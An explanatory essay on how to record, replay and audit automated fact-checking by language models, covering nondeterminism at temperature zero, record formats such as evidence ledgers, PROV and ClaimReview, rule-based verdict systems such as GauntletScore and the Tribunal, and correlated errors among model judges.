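To test a justification by changing the evidence, an outsider has to run the judge again, which is possible only if the operator has kept what the judge received. "Repeating a check" can mean replaying a saved run, rerunning the same system, or repeating the work with another system or person. Each requires different records and can establish different things.

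In a replay, an auditor passes the judge's saved reply through the validation rules again, without calling a model, and compares the result with the published verdict. A mismatch means the record is incomplete or the operator's code has changed. The auditor can also switch off a rule to see what the verdict would have been without it, which is how Pavlíček and colleagues measured the negative effect of their rules. A replay can't show that the model would give the same reply again, or even that a model wrote it.

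A rerun sends the saved packet to the same model with the same settings. It shows how stable the verdict is, and every test that removes or alters a passage depends on the rerun. But a stable verdict can still be wrong, because a model that misreads "Belgium" as "France" may do so every time.

To repeat a check, another person, or a system built on a different model, starts from the claim alone and searches, reads and decides afresh. Fact-checkers promise readers this kind of repetition in their code. It can turn up pages that the original search missed, but it reveals little about how the first system reached its verdict. Agreement between two systems is also weaker evidence than it seems, because models share errors. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, a proposed format for recording claims, cites a 2025 comparison of more than 350 models by Kim, Garg and others, in which two models that both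 got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

### The same request, a different verdict

Pavlíček and colleagues ran their system at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token. They also fixed the seed, the number that determines any random choices. Their single-search system judged the same 293 claims twice with the small stores. The request to the judge for each claim was identical in both runs, but 20 verdicts changed. Seven went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, so the number of correct verdicts fell only from 215 to 212.

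With the full collections, a second run changed 32 verdicts, or one in nine, although all but one of the requests were identical. The number correct went from 151 to 152, so accuracy can stay almost the same even when many individual verdicts change.

Other pairs of runs gave identical replies, including two consecutive runs on the 714 further Wikipedia claims and two runs with the full collections, one with the 293 claims in their original order and one in reverse. Yet this last pair differed from an earlier run on 32 verdicts, and Pavlíček and colleagues could not explain why. They suspect the server, which reuses stored work from earlier requests and had been reloading the model about a hundred times an hour. Using one loaded copy of the model for every call reduced the variation, but they did not test the cause directly.

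Results can vary more when an agent chooses its own searches, because a small difference in one reply may lead to a different query. When the researchers ran their agent on two machines, 28 of the 293 verdicts differed, and the judge received a different request for 68 claims. Without the saved requests, nobody could tell whether a different verdict came from different evidence or from the judge itself.

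If ten independent reruns all return *supported*, the auditor can be 95% confident that the judge gives other verdicts less than about 26% of the time. But consecutive runs may not be independent. In these results they agreed perfectly, while runs further apart did not, so it is safer to spread the reruns over several days.

### Why fixed settings don't fix the reply

The best-understood cause of this variation is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

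A server usually processes requests from several users in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which numbers are added. How busy the server is can therefore change the values computed for a reply. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed controls only random sampling, so it doesn't prevent this.

The rounding differences can change a model's choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's choices when it processed texts alone and in a batch of 32. Its top choice changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading tokens were closest.

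Even such a small rate adds up over a long reply. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, a 300-token justification would have a 43% chance of at least one change. Most changes probably affect only the wording. But later tokens can depend on earlier ones, so if the judge writes its reasoning before its verdict, a different word early on can lead to a different label.

The amount of variation depends on the model and the server. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, compared with less than a tenth for Llama 3.1 8B. Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different replies, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no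 longer affected the output, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that this fix makes a model run about half as fast. Another method needs less computation because it recalculates only the risky steps, which were 8% to 18.6% of the total in the models they considered. An operator could reserve the slower mode for disputed verdicts. The reruns would then match one another, but they might not match the published reply unless the operator had used the same mode for it.

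Agreement can also be accidental. No batch size they tried affected one of their models when inputs were 512 tokens long, but at 384 tokens, a batch of eight slightly shifted more than half of that model's steps. Perfect agreement on 714 claims is therefore good evidence about those runs but doesn't guarantee agreement under other conditions.

### The order of the passages

A record also needs to include the order of the passages in the packet. On AVeriTeC with the small stores, two versions of Pavlíček and colleagues' system gave the judge the same passages for 99 of 100 claims, but in a different order for 31. One version was 65% accurate and the other 61%. Variation between runs could explain some or all of this difference.

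*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* provides stronger evidence. The researchers placed the evidence at eleven positions in prompts of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and filled the rest with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. The five open models were generally most accurate when the evidence was at the beginning or end of the prompt. At every prompt length, Qwen2.5-7B was right on at least 69% of one set of Wikipedia claims when the evidence came at the start, and on at most 63% when it came halfway through.

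A packet of eight relevant passages is a milder test than a few sentences buried in unrelated text, so the position of the evidence may matter less in a real fact-checker. An auditor can measure its effect on a particular verdict by shuffling the passages and rerunning the judge a few times.

### Pages that change and models that disappear

A saved link may not lead back to the evidence. In Pavlíček and colleagues' sample, 99 AVeriTeC claims had annotations that cited web pages. The dataset's archived collection contained every cited page for only 39 of those claims, and none of the cited pages for 33.

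This measures the gaps in one collection, not how quickly pages vanish. Some gaps may come from failed attempts to save a page. When Akhtar and colleagues built the collection for their 2025 competition, they extracted usable text from about 58% of the addresses. An operator should therefore open each copy when saving it, while the original is still available.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that results from closed models also become impossible to reproduce as providers change what they offer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that a provider may even put a new version behind an unchanged name without telling anyone. For the competition, Akhtar and colleagues therefore accepted only open-weights models. They ran every entry themselves on one type of machine and did not let the systems call outside models or search engines.

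Pavlíček and colleagues recorded a hash of their model file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. The code changes if the file does, so anyone with a copy can confirm that it is the same model. The operator of a closed model can usually record only its name, version and date of use. Once the provider retires that model, an auditor can still replay the saved run or repeat the check, but can't rerun the original model.

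### A record for the Acme claim

A sufficient record contains the input and output of every step, including anything it discarded. The table is an invented example for the Acme claim.

| What to keep | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim, date and evidence policy | "The founder of Acme was born in France." Checked on 3 December 2026. The judge may use only the packet. |
| Split into sub-claims | None. The program left the claim whole. |
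| Queries, with place and time | "Acme founder": 12 results. "Mira Acme birthplace": 9 results. "Alder country": no results. "Alder city": 14 results. |
| Candidates | All 35 results, with their ranks, scores and the reason for the cut-off. |
| Saved pages | The text, address, retrieval time and hash of each page. |
| Packet, in order | 1. Mira founded Acme. 2. Mira was born in Alder. 3. Alder is a city in France. |
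| Judge | Hash of the model file, full prompt, temperature 0, seed 42. |
| Raw reply | *Supported*. Each passage marked as partial support, with confidence 0.9. Full justification attached. |
| Rule changes | The matching-stance rule changed *supported* to *not enough information*. |
| Other runs | Two on 4 December, with the same reply and the same rule change. |
| Human edits | None. |
| Published verdict | *Not enough information*. |

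Here the record shows that a rule overrode the judge's verdict. If the auditor reprocesses the judge's reply under a rule that lets several passages jointly support a claim, the verdict becomes *supported* without another model call. Someone who repeats the check can also try queries that the system didn't use.

Outsiders also need access to the record to repeat the check. Pavlíček and colleagues kept their packets, prompts, replies and analysis code, but provide them only on request.

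### Four designs for such a record

Researchers have proposed several ways to organise this material. No published study has tested whether a second person could repeat a fact-check using the records from any of the four designs below.

Chen and colleagues' evidence ledger is the simplest. They tested it on 2,335 claims from AVeriTeC, SciFact and CLIMATE-FEVER. The datasets supplied the evidence, so the test involved no search. The AI agent that filled in the ledger correctly identified the relation between claim and evidence in 67.6% of cases, but recognised only 44 of 192 cases of mixed evidence.

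The agent flagged for author review 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that had a problem, along with 295 of the 900 sound ones. Of the 770 claims it didn't flag, 165 (21%) had a problem. An author could use the ledger to decide which claims to review first, but not which ones to skip.

The agent did far better than a classifier based on word statistics, but that classifier was right only 38.3% of the time, slightly less than the 38.5% that always answering "supported" would have scored. Chen and colleagues did not test the same agent without a ledger, so the results measure the agent's judgement more than the benefit of keeping a ledger. Their paper also doesn't name the model behind the agent, so nobody else could rerun the test.

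This kind of ledger doesn't record how the passages reached the packet. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026), a separate system despite its name, addresses this with a graph that connects an AI agent's claims to its logged actions. The bottom layer is a direct copy of the log, with every message, command and result. A model then groups these entries into steps and adds links such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". For Acme, a reviewer could start at the verdict, follow a "supports" link to the Alder passage and continue to the query that found it.

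Kim and colleagues demonstrate the system on two tasks, analysing air-quality data and adding a function to a software library. In the first, the graph linked the reported daily pollution pattern to the tables and plot behind it, and to a failed script and its repair. They did not measure whether reviewers worked faster or caught more errors. They also warn that the links the model makes can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so reviewers need to be able to open the underlying log.

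Sauron, the system described in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), also keeps rejected evidence. An investigating model proposes a statement and gives the exact place in the source that should establish it. A program compares exact values. A separate model call checks anything that needs interpretation, receiving only the statement and the cited passage, not the investigating model's reasoning. Sauron stores accepted and rejected statements, with a reason for each rejection, and gives every verdict a receipt that lists the evidence used.

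For Acme, the store might show that the investigator cited Mira's birth record as proof of Alder's country and that the check rejected this. But the store holds only statements the investigator proposed, so it would not include a search result the investigator ignored. The operator would therefore still need to save the candidate list.

Sanayei and colleagues tested whether Sauron could detect whether a personal-assistant agent had met its user's requirements. On 2,586 requirements from 100 tasks, its F1 for finding unmet requirements was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the best competing method. On a separate set with planted faults, it caught 97% of them and raised false alarms on 2% of clean cases. In a smaller test, switching off the check of each statement lowered F1 by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%.

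These results are strong, but they come from tasks where the evidence is a log and a set of files, not the open web. Sauron also counts a requirement as unmet if it runs out of budget. That default would have to change for fact-checking, where the system should return *not enough information* rather than *refuted*.

Kadaboina's Pramāṇa is a shared format meant to let an outsider check claims from different companies' systems offline. Each claim comes with an attestation, a structured statement of what kind of claim it is, who made it, when, and on what basis. The four kinds are measurement, inference, analogy and citation. A citation attestation holds the source's address, an exact quotation and the time of retrieval, and comes with a hash and signature. The check returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable".

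The Acme verdict would need three citations and one inference. Ordinary code can check the citations by comparing the quotations and hashes with the sources, with the same result every time. Such code could also check the inference that Acme's founder was born in France if someone wrote a suitable rule. If a language model checks it instead, Kadaboina promises only that an auditor can run the check again and compare the answers.

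If a cited page no longer matches its hash, the verifier has to reject the citation, even if only a date in the corner has changed. On the live web, this check is practical only with an archived copy of the page or a hash of just the relevant text.

Kadaboina tested the format's logic and software but not its use in fact-checking. An automated search through 38,563 possible states found no violation of the format's rules, one of which is that the system can't both suppress a claim and show it to a user. The software also passed 84 tests. A pilot on 100 programming problems tested the alternative, having models review other models' work, but Kadaboina acknowledges that the pilot does not validate Pramāṇa.

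### PROV and ClaimReview

Two established formats cover parts of such a record. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes where things came from. It has three basic elements: entities, such as a saved page; activities, such as a search or a call to the judge; and agents, the people or programs responsible. Links between them can record that the packet came from certain pages and that the judge used the packet.

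PROV leaves the method of verification to each field, as Kadaboina notes. A PROV record can show that the judge received the Alder passage, but the standard has no relation for whether the passage supports or refutes the claim. It also doesn't require an operator to record failed queries or rejected results. An operator can add terms for all of this, but other people's software can interpret those terms only if it supports them too.

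ClaimReview is a format that fact-checkers add to their articles so that search engines and other programs can find them. It identifies the claim, who made it, who checked it and the rating. Akhtar and colleagues used it to collect the articles behind their test claims. Its general-purpose fields can hold a list of sources, but it has no dedicated fields for the queries, the packet, the raw reply or a rule change, so it is useful for finding a verdict but not for replaying the check. An operator could use a ClaimReview entry for the published verdict and a PROV record for the steps behind it.

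### What the records cost

Text takes little space to store. The collection for Akhtar and colleagues' 1,000 claims contains about 2.5 billion tokens, or roughly 10 gigabytes at four characters per token. Saving only the candidate passages would take far less, since forty passages of 2,400 characters come to under 100 kilobytes per search. Images and complete page layouts take more space, but sometimes the evidence is in a picture or chart.

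An operator that republishes complete copies of news articles may infringe the publishers' copyright, depending on the country. A reasonable compromise is to publish the quoted passages, addresses and hashes, and to give auditors access to the full copies under an agreement. Other readers can check a copy they find elsewhere against the hash, but the hash is useless to them if no other copy survives.

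Keeping records for a long time puts privacy at risk. The claims a person asks a system to check could reveal an illness or a political opinion, and a saved page may contain personal details that its publisher has since removed. EU privacy law requires a legal basis for keeping such data and doesn't allow an operator to keep it longer than necessary. But once the operator deletes the packet, nobody can rerun the judge on it. Separating users' identities from the claims they submit solves part of the privacy problem, but doesn't help when the claim itself is about a private person.

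A complete and genuine record can also mislead. Suppose a borderline claim gets *supported* in 30% of runs. An operator who wants that verdict and runs the judge five times has an 83% chance of getting it at least once, and can publish only that run's full log. A signature would show only that nobody had altered the log since the operator signed it. Independent reruns would probably expose the instability, and an outside service that logged every request as it was made would make the other four runs hard to hide.

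Even a complete record doesn't prove that its sources are true. If a website invents Mira's birthplace, the saved page will match its hash, the quotation will match the page, and every rerun may return *supported*. Kadaboina accepts that Pramāṇa can't stop someone from placing a fabricated source at an address they control. To expose the invention, someone has to repeat the check with a source that doesn't depend on that website, such as a birth register.

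## Verdicts computed by fixed rules

Anyone can exactly repeat one step in the invented Acme record, the rule that changed *supported* to *not enough information*. Some developers use fixed rules to produce the whole verdict. Their models make only small judgements, such as whether a quotation places Alder in France, and the system saves each one. Ordinary code then combines them. Anyone with the judgements and the rules can recompute the verdict without calling a model, and work out which judgement would have to be different to change it.

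The fixed rules explain more reliably than a written justification how the verdict follows from the judgements. But the judgements can still be wrong, and the code carries any error through to the verdict.

### GauntletScore

In GauntletScore, the commercial system that Hobbs and Hinson built and sell, a fast model first identifies the type of claim and what needs checking. For each part of the claim, the system then asks several models, which Hobbs and Hinson call readers, a question with a fixed set of answers. An evidence ledger stores every answer with its reader, source and strength.

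A scorer combines the answers using likelihood ratios. An answer's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that answer is if the claim is true than if it is false. The scorer starts at even odds and multiplies them by each answer's ratio. It limits how far any one answer can move the odds, gives partial answers less weight, and counts evidence from the same origin only once.

In an invented example, one answer about the Acme claim has a ratio of 4 and another has a ratio of 3. If they rest on separate sources, the odds are 1 × 4 × 3, or 12 to 1, which is a probability of 92%. If both sources copied the same company biography, only one answer counts, and the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%.

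The rule about shared origins helps only when the system detects the copying. The result also depends on the starting odds. If three in four claims of this kind were false, a scorer that accounted for this would start at odds of 1 to 3 that the claim is true, and two independent answers would raise the odds only to 4 to 1.

A contradiction counts only if two readers agree on it. Readers A and B are fast commercial models that read every claim. Reader C, a slower general-purpose model, also reads the claim unless A and B both confidently label it supported. If the readers disagree, a weighted vote decides. If only one reader flagged a sentence placing Alder in Belgium, that sentence would not count against the Acme claim. Hobbs and Hinson accept this because false alarms waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker.

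GauntletScore scores 79.51% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 77.85% for Reader A alone and 77.34% for Reader B alone. About half of the lead over Reader A comes from one of the 11 datasets, where GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported news summaries and Reader A caught 21. Without that dataset, the lead is 0.90 points and still statistically significant.

On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore got 80.00% and Reader C got 79.63%, a difference well within the uncertainty. Asking one strong model a single question worked about as well as the whole system, so the main reason to prefer GauntletScore is its record of each verdict.

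The test did not measure that advantage. Hobbs and Hinson switched off retrieval and the weighing of multiple sources because the benchmark supplies one text for each claim, and they acknowledge that this setup only partly tested the scorer. They also did not evaluate the audit reports that the system produces in normal use, which contain the sources, the passages it relied on and any readings that a second reader did not confirm.

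Outsiders can't recompute the verdicts because Hobbs and Hinson keep the prompts, rules, thresholds and readers' identities secret. A customer can inspect the stored answers but can't check that they lead to the verdict. Hobbs and Hinson did publish their predictions and scoring script, which are enough to confirm the 79.51%.

The ledger made it possible to trace all 29,320 verdicts to the stage that decided them. One rule, which compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source, wrongly rejected 107 supported claims and correctly rejected 29 unsupported ones. Those are about 0.47% of all supported claims and 0.45% of all unsupported ones, so the rule barely changed balanced accuracy across the pooled claims. But a person reviewing its rejections would find nearly four supported claims for every unsupported one.

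### The Tribunal

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, study a procedure called the Tribunal and publish its prompts and rules. It works as follows:

1. Two model calls, the advocate and the challenger, read the claim and the packet separately. Each proposes findings, which consist of exact quotations and a relation to the claim, either *supports* or *refutes*.
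2. Code searches for each quotation in the passage it cites and drops any that does not appear there as one continuous stretch of text.
3. An auditing model reads the claim, the passages and the remaining quotations, without seeing the proposed relation or who proposed it. It decides whether the quotations show the claim to be true, false or neither.
4. Code admits a finding only if the auditing model's reading matches the proposed relation and the finding passes several further rules.
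5. Code derives the verdict. If every admitted finding supports the claim, the verdict is *supported*. If every one refutes it, the verdict is *refuted*. Findings on both sides give *conflicting evidence*, and with no admitted findings the Tribunal abstains.

A certificate is a decided verdict together with its findings and citations. A final model call writes an explanation but can't change the verdict.

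The proposed relation is hidden from the model because a model shown someone else's answer tends to move towards it. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an experiment in which earlier scores influenced a judging model even after it was told to ignore them.

The three Acme quotations could form a single finding, but the code accepts only inferences that the auditing model labels direct or numerical. If the model labeled the chain from Mira to Alder to France indirect, the Tribunal would abstain on the claim even though the packet proves it.

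The main test used 300 AVeriTeC claims, with 105 labelled *supported*, 105 *refuted*, 45 *not enough information* and 45 *conflicting*. Each packet mixed the annotators' questions and answers with similar items written for other claims, and none of the procedures could search. Abstentions counted as *not enough information*. The models in the table are Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters.

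| Procedure | Correct, of 300 | Decided verdicts | Share of those correct | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 |
| Vote of five by the 9B judge | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 |
| Tribunal with 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 |
| Tribunal with 9B proposing and 27B auditing | 153 | 149 | 79% | 17,449 |
| One 27B judge | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 |

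Across six ways of assigning models to roles, the Tribunal alone got between 153 and 164 claims right. Its certificates were correct 77% to 81% of the time, but it abstained on 131 to 148 claims. The 9B version abstained on 132, and the single 9B judge was right on 63 of those. No version got any of the conflicting claims right, because the Tribunal almost never admits findings on both sides.

The 9B Tribunal was somewhat more accurate than the judge on the 166 claims it certified, with 130 correct verdicts to the judge's 121. An operator could therefore keep the judge's verdict and replace it only when the Tribunal issues a certificate. This gave 195 correct verdicts, one fewer than the vote of five, using a similar number of tokens. It also overturned seven of the judge's correct verdicts. The choice between a vote and a record of quoted findings depends on how good those findings are.

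Pavlíček and colleagues scored only the labels, so the findings behind a correct certificate may still be poor. In an earlier comparison, the Tribunal corrected three of the judge's verdicts, but the researchers read its reasoning and found it unsound for two of them.

#### The auditing model decides most cases

Changing the models that propose findings made little difference. Two Tribunals with the same auditing model reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, even when one used the weakest judge in the study as its challenger. When the proposing models were the same but the auditing models differed in size, the outcomes matched on only 72% to 75% of claims. In practice, the Tribunal works much like a second judge that reads quotations without being told what they are meant to prove.

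One claim said that two named men had thrown bacon at a mosque and been sentenced to eight months in jail. The packet described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The 9B auditing model counted this as support, as the annotators did, but the larger auditing models did not. The code applied the same rules in both cases, so the verdict depended on how strictly the auditing model judged the evidence.

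This strictness also explains why the larger judge scored worse than the smaller one, because it abstained far more often and the benchmark usually counted abstentions as errors. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompts with the 9B model and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about larger models in general.

The code itself caused some abstentions. For a claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's economy, the packet contained figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. In one Tribunal, both proposing models quoted these figures as refuting the claim, and the auditing model agreed. But the auditing model gave the period of comparison as 2017 to 2020, and a rule in the code rejects any numerical comparison over a period that the claim doesn't state. All six Tribunals abstained, although three single judges returned the correct *refuted*. When a rule is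 public, a critic can at least identify a mistake like this and recompute the verdict without it.

#### Decisions without the evidence

The researchers also removed the annotated evidence, leaving only passages written for other claims. The 9B judge still decided 43 of the 300 claims, and the 9B Tribunal decided 38, which is not a clear improvement. With the 27B auditing model, the Tribunal decided 25, compared with 21 for the single 27B judge.

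One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. An unrelated passage attributed a news story to "a prank website called React 365". Both proposing models quoted this passage as refuting the vegan claim, and the 9B auditing model agreed. The quotation was genuine and the readings matched, so the code issued a certificate for *refuted*. The 27B auditing model rejected the same quotation.

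Between 63% and 81% of the verdicts reached without the annotated evidence matched the benchmark's label. Some of the remaining passages may have settled the claims, but some verdicts may also have come from parametric knowledge, since a model can quote a passage to justify a verdict it reached without using that passage.

### What a quotation check can establish

GAVEL, which Ruoyu Xu, Gaoxiang Li and Victor Sheng published in the Findings of ACL 2026, uses a similar check. Its debaters must tie each sub-claim to specific evidence, and code confirms that the cited passages and quotations exist. A judging model then chooses the evidence and the label, so code doesn't compute the verdict. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the check shows only that a quotation is present, not that it means what the debater claims.

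Suppose a passage reads "Contrary to rumour, Mira was not born in France." A debater could quote "born in France" and pass. The Tribunal's code would also accept the quotation, because it requires only two words and eight characters. The Tribunal relies on its auditing model, which is given the whole passage, to catch quotations that mislead in this way.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers written by AI research agents and tries to trace each reported number to its source. Its results suggest that finding a number in the sources is weak evidence that it came from the right one. On a held-out sample, a check that only searched the sources for each number accepted 87% of the numbers that had the wrong source or none. A stricter check, which also considers whether the number comes from the result that the paper says it does, was right about 95% of the numbers it certified, but it certified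 only 34% of those that could be traced. An operator who relies on the stricter check will wrongly certify few numbers but leave many for people to review.

*EviSearch* (2026), a system that extracts data from reports of clinical trials, adds a separate reading in which the checking model finds the value itself before it receives the values that other models proposed. The software withholds those values, so the safeguard doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. This separation is stricter than the Tribunal's, where the auditing model doesn't receive the proposed relation but does receive the words the proposer identified as important. If a further independent reading of the cited page doesn't reproduce a value, EviSearch keeps the value but marks it as uncorroborated and sends it for review.

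### Programs, proofs and argument graphs

Researchers have also tried to make the reasoning between the evidence and the verdict explicit. In ProgramFC, which Liangming Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model writes a short program for each claim. A program for the Acme claim in this style would be:

```
founder = Question("Who founded Acme?")
city = Question("In which city was {founder} born?")
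fact = Verify("{city} is in France")
label = Predict(fact)
```

Code runs the lines in order, while models answer the questions and check the facts. Anyone can see where a wrong answer entered and rerun the program from there. But the model can write the wrong program. If it asked where Acme was founded instead of where its founder was born, every line could run correctly and the verdict would still be about a different claim. A newer system, *Program-Guided Refinement with Debate*, also turns claims into executable subtasks and adds a debate between models.

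ProoFVer (2022), by Amrith Krishna, Sebastian Riedel and Andreas Vlachos, builds natural-logic proofs from the wording of a claim and its evidence. A model matches pieces of the claim with pieces of the evidence and labels how each pair relates. A simple state machine then processes the labels in order and returns the verdict. For a plain positive claim, it stays at *supported* while the evidence means the same as the claim or something more specific, such as "Paris" where the claim has "France". A pair that can't both be true, such as "Belgium" and "France", moves it to *refuted*, and an unrelated pair moves it to *not enough information*.

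Such a proof is easy to recompute and fairly easy to read. But it depends entirely on the model's labels, and these relations between words don't cover arithmetic. Programs handle calculations and chains of questions more naturally, but each line can hide a larger judgement.

#### Graphs that a user can contest

An argument graph gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1 and links it to whatever it supports or attacks. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) have a model write the arguments and rate their strengths. A fixed formula then computes the claim's strength, and the system returns *true* if the result is above 0.5.

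The formula first combines all the supporting arguments into one strength, s, and all the attacking arguments into another, a. Two arguments with strengths v₁ and v₂ combine to 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂). If the claim starts with a score of b, its final strength is:

- b + (1 − b)(s − a) if the support is stronger
- b − b(a − s) if the attack is stronger
- b if they are equal.

Suppose the Acme claim starts at 0.5. A company biography supports it with a strength of 0.8, a newspaper profile supports it with 0.6, and an atlas that places Alder in Belgium attacks it with 0.7. The combined support is 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92, and subtracting the attack leaves 0.22. The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.61, so the verdict is *true*.

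A user discovers that the newspaper copied the biography, and removes the profile. The strength falls to 0.55. The user also lowers the biography to 0.6 because the company wrote it. The attack is now stronger, so the strength falls to 0.45 and the verdict becomes *false*.

Freedman and colleagues call this property contestability. Anyone can calculate how an edit to the graph will change the result, whereas telling a chatbot that it is wrong may or may not change its answer. Unlike GauntletScore's scorer, which is meant to detect copied sources, the formula does not detect them, so here the user had to find the copy.

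The recomputation shows exactly how the scores produced the verdict but not why the model assigned those scores. In one example, Freedman and colleagues' system correctly accepted the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, with a strength of 0.75. The supporting argument had a strength of 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. If the system used the formula above, the claim's starting score must have been about 0.71, because a neutral score of 0.5 would have given a final strength of only 0.575. Most of the final strength would then have come from the score the model gave the claim before considering the arguments. The arguments also came from the model's own knowledge rather than from retrieved sources, so the graph alone doesn't connect the verdict to any evidence.

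Accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary prompting. Later systems build on this approach. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several models, and Wadhwa and Kumar (2026) report in *ART* that their reasoning trees outperformed strong baselines on several datasets.

*Contestable Multi-Agent Debate with Arena-based Argumentative Computation for Multimedia Verification* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attaches sources to the arguments. It checks what an image or video shows, where and when, who is involved, why someone posted it and whether it is authentic. Users can accept, reject, edit or add arguments, and the system recomputes the scores and logs the changes.

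Their one worked example concerns the claim that a video showed an Indian Rafale fighter jet in a particular military operation. A caption supported the claim, two arguments attacked it, and the final score was 0.18. An outsider can work backwards from that score using the published formula, which differs from Freedman and colleagues'. If the claim started at a neutral score, the attacks outweighed the support by about 1.33, where a single argument can contribute at most 1.

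The system sends a claim for further review if its score is between 0.45 and 0.55. A single supporting argument with a strength of 0.34 and no opposition gives a score just above 0.55, so a claim could skip review on the basis of one weak piece of evidence. Nguyen and colleagues did not report an accuracy test that would show how often this happens.

### Do the readers make the same mistakes?

Combining several readers works best when they make different mistakes. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) measured how often readers built on one model are wrong about the same claim. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat played a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. They read the same evidence, judged the claim, read one another's arguments and judged it again. A fixed rule then combined their votes.

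The table shows how strongly their errors were correlated, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they were always wrong on the same claims. The range covers six datasets with 1,950 examples in all.

| Pair | Range across datasets | All datasets together |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic and advocate | 0.29 to 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Skeptic and domain expert | 0.41 to 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Advocate and domain expert | 0.67 to 0.93 | 0.86 |

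These correlations greatly reduce the value of agreement. Suppose each reader is right 80% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. One reader's answer of *supported* then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. If two readers were independent, their agreement would have a ratio of 16. With a correlation of 0.86, both are wrong about 18% of the time instead of 4%, and the ratio is only about 4.4. The second reader adds almost no evidence, but a scorer that assumed independence would record odds four times as high as one reader's answer justifies.

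The different roles produced some diversity, since the skeptic's errors were only weakly related to the advocate's on one dataset. But Ji's rule often wasted this diversity because it applied any two-vote majority before giving the skeptic a veto. The advocate and the domain expert, who held nearly the same opinion, could therefore outvote the skeptic.

More discussion and better prompts did not solve the problem. Second-round arguments were mostly very similar to what the readers had already written. When Ji tested the original prompts and seven rewritten versions on 120 claims, 49 claims got the wrong verdict under every version. The panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above a single judge to 4.4 points below it, depending on the dataset. The single judge used a different model, so that comparison can't show the effect of debate, but this doesn't affect the correlations within the panel.

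Using models from different providers, as GauntletScore does for its three readers, may not be enough to prevent shared errors. In the Tribunal study, Pavlíček and colleagues measured shared errors on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than the judges' accuracy predicts and 1 means complete overlap. The 27B Qwen judge and Google's 31B Gemma 4 scored 0.78, higher than the 0.52 for the two sizes of Qwen. When the 27B Qwen and Gemma were both wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict in 115 of 124 cases. Much of this overlap probably reflects a shared tendency to return undecided verdicts under the same prompt, since each judge recognised only 44 of the 105 supported claims.

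Judges built on different models can still miss the same evidence. In *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification*, Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues (2026) had two models argue over claims about COVID-19 before three judges built on different models. The judges split on about half the claims, and the mixed panel was 3.3 points more accurate than panels built on a single judge. When the researchers stopped the debaters from searching for more evidence, the judges agreed more often but accuracy fell by 7.5 points, a sign that they had all missed the same evidence.

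That system's final rule, which records a claim as *supported* if the panel returns *inconclusive*, is also worth checking before reuse. Chowdhury and colleagues justify the rule by analogy with the presumption of innocence, and their test included only claims labelled *supported* or *refuted*. If the system were used on claims from the public, the rule would label claims *supported* even when evidence was lacking.

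Lo, Shalin and Garrett (2026), in *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning*, also report higher accuracy than panels built on one model. Their system adds adversarial evaluation and retrieval over several steps, and both contributed to the gain, so it is unclear how much the choice of models mattered.

An operator can measure how reliable an agreement is by counting how often it is right on labelled claims. Hobbs and Hinson report that Readers A and B settled 5,911 claims without Reader C and were right on 5,837 of them. About 78% of the benchmark's claims are supported, which is odds of 3.5 to 1, while 5,837 right and 74 wrong is odds of 79 to 1. The two readers' confident agreement therefore multiplied the odds by about 22. More than half of the benchmark's claims come from one dataset of generated answers, so the ratio could be very different for political claims, and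 an operator would have to count again for those.

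## Do people catch errors with the evidence in view?

A published record of every judgement, source and rule behind a verdict is useful only if readers notice the mistakes. Researchers have tested whether they do by showing people a mixture of right and wrong verdicts, either alone or with an explanation, source passages, or arguments for both sides.

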